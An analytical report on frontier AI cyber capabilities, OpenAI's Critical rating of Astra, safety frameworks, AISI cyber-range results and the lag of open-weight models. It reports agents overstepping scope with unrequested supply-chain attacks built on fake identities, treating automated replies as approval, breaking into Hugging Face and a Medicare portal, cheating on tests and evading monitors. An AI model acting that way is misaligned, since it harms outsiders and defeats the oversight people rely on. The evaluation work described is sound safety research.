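On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating.

One of the two kinds of evidence OpenAI published came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored about half that in May. Because ExploitBench's browser-engine flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

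The other evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

The assessments are better evidence for the Critical level than ExploitBench, which gives the model the flaw at the start. However, their examples cover very few products, while the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts contributed. The evidence for a specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, is broader. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said in November that the model had found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel,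 588 of them previously unknown. Again, "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work people did. All of this evidence concerns software, so it doesn't show whether either model can deceive a person.

OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when its agents used zero-days to break into Hugging Face in July, and Astra was not involved. A few zero-days against one company may fall short of "many hardened real-world critical systems". But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A threshold offers little protection if the developer doesn't notice a model approaching it.

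### What the Critical level required

The High level mainly requires safeguards before release, while the Critical level also requires them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

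OpenAI stopped only some of its work on Astra. From 7 August, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. That pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so we can't attribute it to the threshold alone. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under the new controls.

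OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

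OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

Safeguards have to stop criminals from misusing the model and stop the model from attacking on its own initiative. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate filters should catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

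Astra did less well in AISI's simulated hacking challenges, where it tried to attack an outsider in about a third of trials. A model with a perfect score on tests for one kind of overstepping may therefore still overstep in other ways. OpenAI cautioned in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Monitoring has limits too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra includes less incriminating information in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

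It is hard to say whether OpenAI met its own requirement. The framework allowed it to resume each piece of work if it had specified adequate safeguards by then. But OpenAI described those safeguards in posts published during the same few weeks, so outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

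OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, but does not appear to have published a replacement. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical in November, and on 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards from training to release. The April 2025 thresholds therefore still seem to be in force.

OpenAI may also weaken the safeguards attached to those thresholds if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This marginal-risk reasoning may matter soon if downloadable models keep catching up with closed ones in about eight months. OpenAI did not use this clause to justify releasing Astra.

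### Rules in California and the EU

OpenAI has a second document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The legal document covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework does not cover harmful manipulation.

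OpenAI uses three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 1 includes practical help with attacks that use known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, so only Tier 3 explicitly lists zero-day exploits as a criterion, and a model can also qualify for that tier by carrying out other kinds of novel attack.

OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation. It defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", which is broad enough to include the call to the help desk, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. It calls its approach "exploratory" and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

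OpenAI's loss-of-control category includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In California, taking someone's money by lying to them can be theft, so an agent that took people's savings this way with nobody directing it could fall into the category without exploiting any software.

However, the tiers for loss of control mostly concern whether a model can work alone and hide its behaviour from the people overseeing it. They don't measure how well a model can deceive a stranger. OpenAI also describes them as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

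OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of losses, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but an attack on software could still meet it more easily than fraud could. A zero-day attack that cost 2,000 companies $500,000 each would reach $1 billion. Agents that took $5,000 from each victim would need 200,000 victims to reach that amount, and if many criminals each ran their own scams, the combined losses probably wouldn't count as one incident.

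### Meta's frameworks

According to TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, the threats in Meta's 2025 framework include automated scams and fraud as well as the discovery and exploitation of zero-days. Meta would stop developing a model if it judged the risk critical, and would not release it in its current state if it judged the risk high.

Even with fraud named, the threshold could still be hard to reach. In version 1.1, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Human fraudsters already run nearly every kind of scam, so a model could meet this test only if the scenario specified a scale or cost that they could not match. Making an existing crime easier counts for little under such a test, which favours claim A.

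Meta has since replaced that version with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. Meta presented the loss-of-control section as new. Manipulation is not a separate domain, so fraud would have to come under one of those three.

The table compares the documents on zero-days and on deceiving people.

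| Document | Zero-days | Deceiving people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High | Not named, but covered as "operationally relevant" flaws | Not named, but could be part of an automated attack |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | Named in one of two conditions | Not named, but could be part of a novel attack |
| OpenAI, framework for the California and EU rules | Named in the top cyber tier | Manipulation listed without tiers, and autonomous theft included under loss of control |
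| Meta, 2025 framework, since replaced | Named | Automated scams and fraud named |
| Meta, current framework | Cybersecurity is one of three domains | No separate domain |

### Do these documents treat deception as the lesser threat?

In practice, OpenAI draws the line at software attacks and other technical abilities, since only these have settled thresholds in its documents. It treats deception differently because it argues that the harm is too small to meet its definition of severe, that society has to deal with much of it, and that monitoring works better than testing. It does not argue that deception by AI is harmless because humans already deceive each other.

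The way developers choose their thresholds also steers them towards software attacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that companies typically start with the worst outcomes they can identify, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. It suggests studying past catastrophes such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, both programs that spread between computers by themselves. A company that starts from such cases will probably worry about exploits before social engineering.

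The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many problems of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical threshold, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything. This is a good objection to removing that threshold, though it doesn't show that any current model is close to it. His argument also barely covers ordinary fraud, which needs much less persuasive power.

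OpenAI's case for monitoring is stronger for fraud than for extreme persuasion. A request for a friendly email to a finance manager may come from a salesman or a thief, and OpenAI may be able to tell which only when the same account requests hundreds of such emails under different names. Testing the model before release can't show who will use it. But OpenAI can monitor only its own services. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computer escapes that monitoring, so somebody would have to measure the model's ability to deceive before its developer released it.

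Methods for measuring AI persuasion are more mature than OpenAI's description of its approach might suggest. Before release, a developer could run tests like those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Deciding which result should trigger stronger safeguards would be harder.

The argument from severity is convincing for thefts from individuals, but much less so when deception gives an attacker access to something important. The XZ operator could have reached a vast number of machines by winning one volunteer's trust. An agent that could repeat this might cause as much damage as one with a zero-day. OpenAI's thresholds for whole attacks are broad enough to include such an agent, but the evidence it published for Astra's rating would not have identified one.

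## Which other milestones would change the assessment?

The comparison with human attackers would change most if an agent could keep up a deception for weeks and use the trust it gained to break into a well-defended system. Few human teams can do that. AI agents have already taken over simulated company networks without help, but no security staff were defending those networks. The assessment also depends on how often agents attack people without being told to, and how soon these abilities reach models that anyone can download.

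### A whole attack without human help

A stolen password or an exploit usually gets an attacker onto one machine. He then has to explore the network, steal more passwords and move from computer to computer until he reaches something valuable. This takes skill and many hours, which limits how many companies a gang can attack at once. If an agent does all of this work, the gang's computing budget becomes the main limit.

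AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the phone call or exploit an attacker would normally use to get in.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version finished six of ten in May. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that range before.

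AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the range took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's own trend data suggest why this was optimistic. In February, it had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, about as long as Zero Energy took to build. Task length was measured by how long a human expert would need.

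Zero Energy has separate Windows networks for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The agent's goal was to recover an encoded form of the research network's administrator password, and it received no advice on how to do so. The table combines the results in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

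| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol held the best result on The Last Ones, but it never solved Zero Energy. The two newer models devised techniques for problems they had not met before, something AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

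However, a mistake in the router's settings gave the agents an easier start than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network had no real users, so the agents had nobody to deceive. It also had no cloud sign-in service, the kind of system where phishing was most common in Mandiant's cases.

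Real companies may be easier targets in other ways. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC had called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. Haigh now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, presumably including that forecast, as probably out of date.

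### Defenders who fight back

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tested whether an agent could evade human defenders. The Last Ones has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can try everything. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was there to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh as saying that the results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team."

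Defenders can test for this by planting decoys, such as a file with a name like "password.txt" left where only an intruder would look. Opening the file sets off an alarm. Snehal Antani, chief executive of the security company Horizon3, told Big Technology that expert human hackers take such decoys 37% of the time and AI attackers 92% of the time. He added that the models usually flagged the file as a possible trap and opened it anyway.

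These are a vendor's figures from an interview that Horizon3 sponsored, so they need independent confirmation. If they are roughly right, decoys could cancel much of the agents' cost advantage. Suppose an attempt costs $170 with an agent and $1,000 with a human expert, every intruder encounters one decoy, and touching it ends the attack. An agent that gets past the decoy 8% of the time would cost about $2,100 per undetected break-in, compared with about $1,600 for a human who gets past it 63% of the time.

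The weakness Antani describes resembles what AISI found in Mythos 5, which continued its attack even when it could identify the maintainer as a real outsider. If the cause is training that rewards finishing the task, developers or attackers might be able to train the weakness away, and the decoy figures could soon be out of date.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence that stealth has improved more slowly than hacking. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same sets of short challenges:

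| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. A live security team can also investigate, change passwords and disconnect machines, so a 52% score on evasion exercises doesn't mean that an agent would escape notice in half of its real attacks.

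Defenders also need to respond quickly once they notice an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the FBI saw attackers using ARTEX gain administrator access in under three hours. An alert raised at midnight is of little use if nobody reads it until nine in the morning. Decoys would work better against agents if touching one automatically cut off the intruder's access.

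The main measure to watch is the share of AI agents' attacks that reach their goal before a staffed security team stops them, compared with the share for expert human attackers facing the same team. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its cyber ranges.

### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI's July incident showed that an agent can decide for itself to deceive an outsider. In September, AISI reported how often GPT-6 Astra did this in a simulation, before its public release and with its cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the set-up. The researchers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking task, in an environment cut off from the internet. In the successful attacks, Astra then went through these steps:

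1. It proposed attacking a target that was not part of the test.
2. It chose a third-party program and wrote malicious code for it.
3. It invented identities and opened accounts for them.
4. It sent harmless contributions to gain trust and posted supportive comments from other false accounts.
5. It persuaded the simulated reviewer to accept the malicious code.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

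A completed attack takes both willingness and skill, so Sol might have scored lower partly because it was worse at hacking. AISI's October follow-up makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It counted attempts to deliver malicious code, whether or not they would have worked, and found a similar gap, with Astra at 32% and Sol at 7%.

Unclear instructions don't fully explain the behaviour either. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose agents send approval requests to an unattended inbox could have the same problem.

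In OpenAI's tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions, in simulated office work.

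Both sets of results can be right. AISI built its simulation around a kind of failure it had already seen and started the model from a record of failed attempts, which creates a strong incentive to leave the permitted area. OpenAI's office tests are closer to what most agents do, so they are more relevant to *q*, the share of ordinary runs in which an agent tries to deceive an outsider. AISI's figure shows how high the share can go under pressure. Astra may also have detected that AISI's environment was simulated, a possibility AISI calls the main limitation of its results.

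The Decoder reports that when AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on hacking tests, all five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Taking a forbidden shortcut in a test is much less serious than defrauding a stranger, but the results show that more than one model will break rules to finish a task.

Agents have also attacked systems outside simulations, as in the Hugging Face breach. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. To estimate how much such attacks add to the harm human attackers cause, researchers would need companies to publish how many times they run agents and how many of those runs end in an attack on a third party.

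### Weeks of deception combined with hacking

Suppose the finance manager's company has patched its servers, given everyone a security key and taught the help desk to call people back. A hacker who deceives nobody may need a zero-day to get in, and a con artist who can't hack may befriend an engineer there but still have no way to reach the company's data. An attacker with both skills can pose as a recruiter, chat with the engineer for three weeks, and then ask him to run a small program for a technical interview. If he runs it on his work computer, it can give the attacker a way into the company's systems.

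That is where AISI's ranges begin. An agent's progress on The Last Ones and Zero Energy therefore makes successful deception more valuable, even if the agent becomes no better at deceiving. Suppose 5% of such approaches get an attacker onto one machine, and he can turn that into control of the network 10% of the time. Then 0.5% of approaches succeed. If an agent raises the 10% to 90%, 4.5% succeed, nine times as many.

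The deception is harder to detect when it lasts several weeks, because the attacker can learn how colleagues talk to each other, wait for a suitable moment and build a record of ordinary behaviour. Some operators already automate part of this. Google found a contractor building a platform to run more than 100,000 accounts for influence campaigns, according to Help Net Security. New accounts go through an "aging" period in which language models imitate ordinary browsing. The same technique could weaken a rule against trusting new accounts, though imitating ordinary browsing is much easier than imitating a useful programmer.

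Attackers already combine deception and hacking, with AI helping at some stages. A suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE posed as recruiters, using AI-generated photographs, and contacted people at cryptocurrency companies. The group sent them to fake meeting sites, where a supposed diagnostic script gave it access. It then changed the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so that starting the tool would download a backdoor. Google's account doesn't suggest that an AI agent planned or ran the campaign, so the case doesn't show that AI can carry out such an attack alone.

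The AI evidence covers only parts of an attack that combines social engineering with hacking. Gressel's agent kept up friendly conversations for a week, but it followed the researchers' plan and did no hacking. The Mythos 5 agent combined false identities with malicious code for 34.5 hours and failed. Astra's combined attacks worked, but on a simulated reviewer, which may have been easier to fool than a person.

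Success over a day or a week doesn't guarantee success over longer periods, because an agent has more chances to make a mistake that exposes it. With a 2% chance of such a mistake each day, it would go undetected for 30 days about 55% of the time, and almost never for the three years of the XZ operation. An even chance of lasting three years would require a daily risk of about one in 1,600. But an attacker who runs a hundred month-long deceptions at once may accept that about 45 of them will be exposed.

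AISI has developed a way to measure how text-based models can assist with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. That is useful for judging help given to a criminal, but testing an agent that runs the operation itself would require more:

- The test should last for weeks, at organisations that agree to take part. Employees would consent in advance to realistic security tests without knowing when they would happen or who would contact them.
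- Professional human testers should attack similar organisations with the same time limit and the same starting information.
- Some attackers should use only deception, others only hacking, and others both. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the combination added anything.
- The organisations' normal defences and security staff should be active.
- Success should mean reaching a harmless marked file, rather than getting a click.
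- The researchers should record the cost and every occasion on which a person helped the agent.

This trial would be expensive. If human teams succeeded at 10% of organisations and agents at 20%, the researchers would need about 200 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, they could reliably detect only a gap as wide as the one between 10% and 50%. A small trial could still show where agents fail, for example by losing track of an invented life story or by attracting attention once inside.

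### Spread to models that anyone can download

Developers can't monitor a model that a criminal runs on his own computer. Training the model to refuse harmful requests also gives little protection, because users can often undo that training. The delay before downloadable models catch up is therefore the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as a closed model from the previous November. The longer estimate is probably more relevant to whole attacks, although AISI considers it weaker evidence because it comes from few ranges.

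Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a task, as it sometimes did, AISI asked again. A long run on a range cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for the closed models it was catching up with. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier.

The next downloadable model, Kimi K3, did better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, found that it finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models finished six or seven times. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, just ahead of the 16 steps reached by Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. This suggests that downloadable models trail closed ones by about five months. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3,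 later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the browser engine in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. A month later, GLM 5.3 came within two percentage points of Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison of browser exploits. A single figure for the delay can therefore hide large differences between skills and between models released weeks apart.

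In December, Haigh cited an AISI estimate that downloadable models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months, and expected downloadable models with hacking abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so a six-month lag would end in March 2027. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its earlier result whether downloadable models would match the large jumps that closed models made in the spring.

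All these estimates concern hacking. Criminals who want to deceive people may not need to wait, because the freely available models in the large university trial already did much better than generic phishing.

### Which would matter most?

Ranked by how much each would change the comparison with human attackers, the five milestones come out as follows:

1. Weeks of deception combined with hacking. Very few people can do this, and each team can run only a few operations at a time. An agent that could do it cheaply would remove both limits, and it would get around defences that stop either kind of attack alone.
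2. Success against active defenders. Skilled humans still seem to be better at staying unnoticed. If agents caught up, companies with good security teams would lose an advantage that companies without such teams never had. This ranks lower because checks on people, such as a compulsory second approval for payments, would still work.
3. Spread to downloadable models. This gives attackers no ability that the best closed models lack, but it lets many more of them use it, out of reach of the developer's monitoring.
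4. Unrequested attacks. They add harm that no human attacker intended, but the high rates come from tests designed to provoke them. If ordinary business use turned out to produce attacks even a small fraction as often, this milestone would belong near the top.
5. A whole attack on a network without active defenders. Skilled people already do this, and agents have now done it repeatedly in simulation. Another success of the same kind would add little.

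The order partly depends on whom we want to protect. A defence ministry already faces patient, skilled attackers, so it should worry most about agents that its security team can't detect. Small firms and volunteer programmers have rarely been worth a skilled attacker's time, so the spread of cheap downloadable models may matter most for them.
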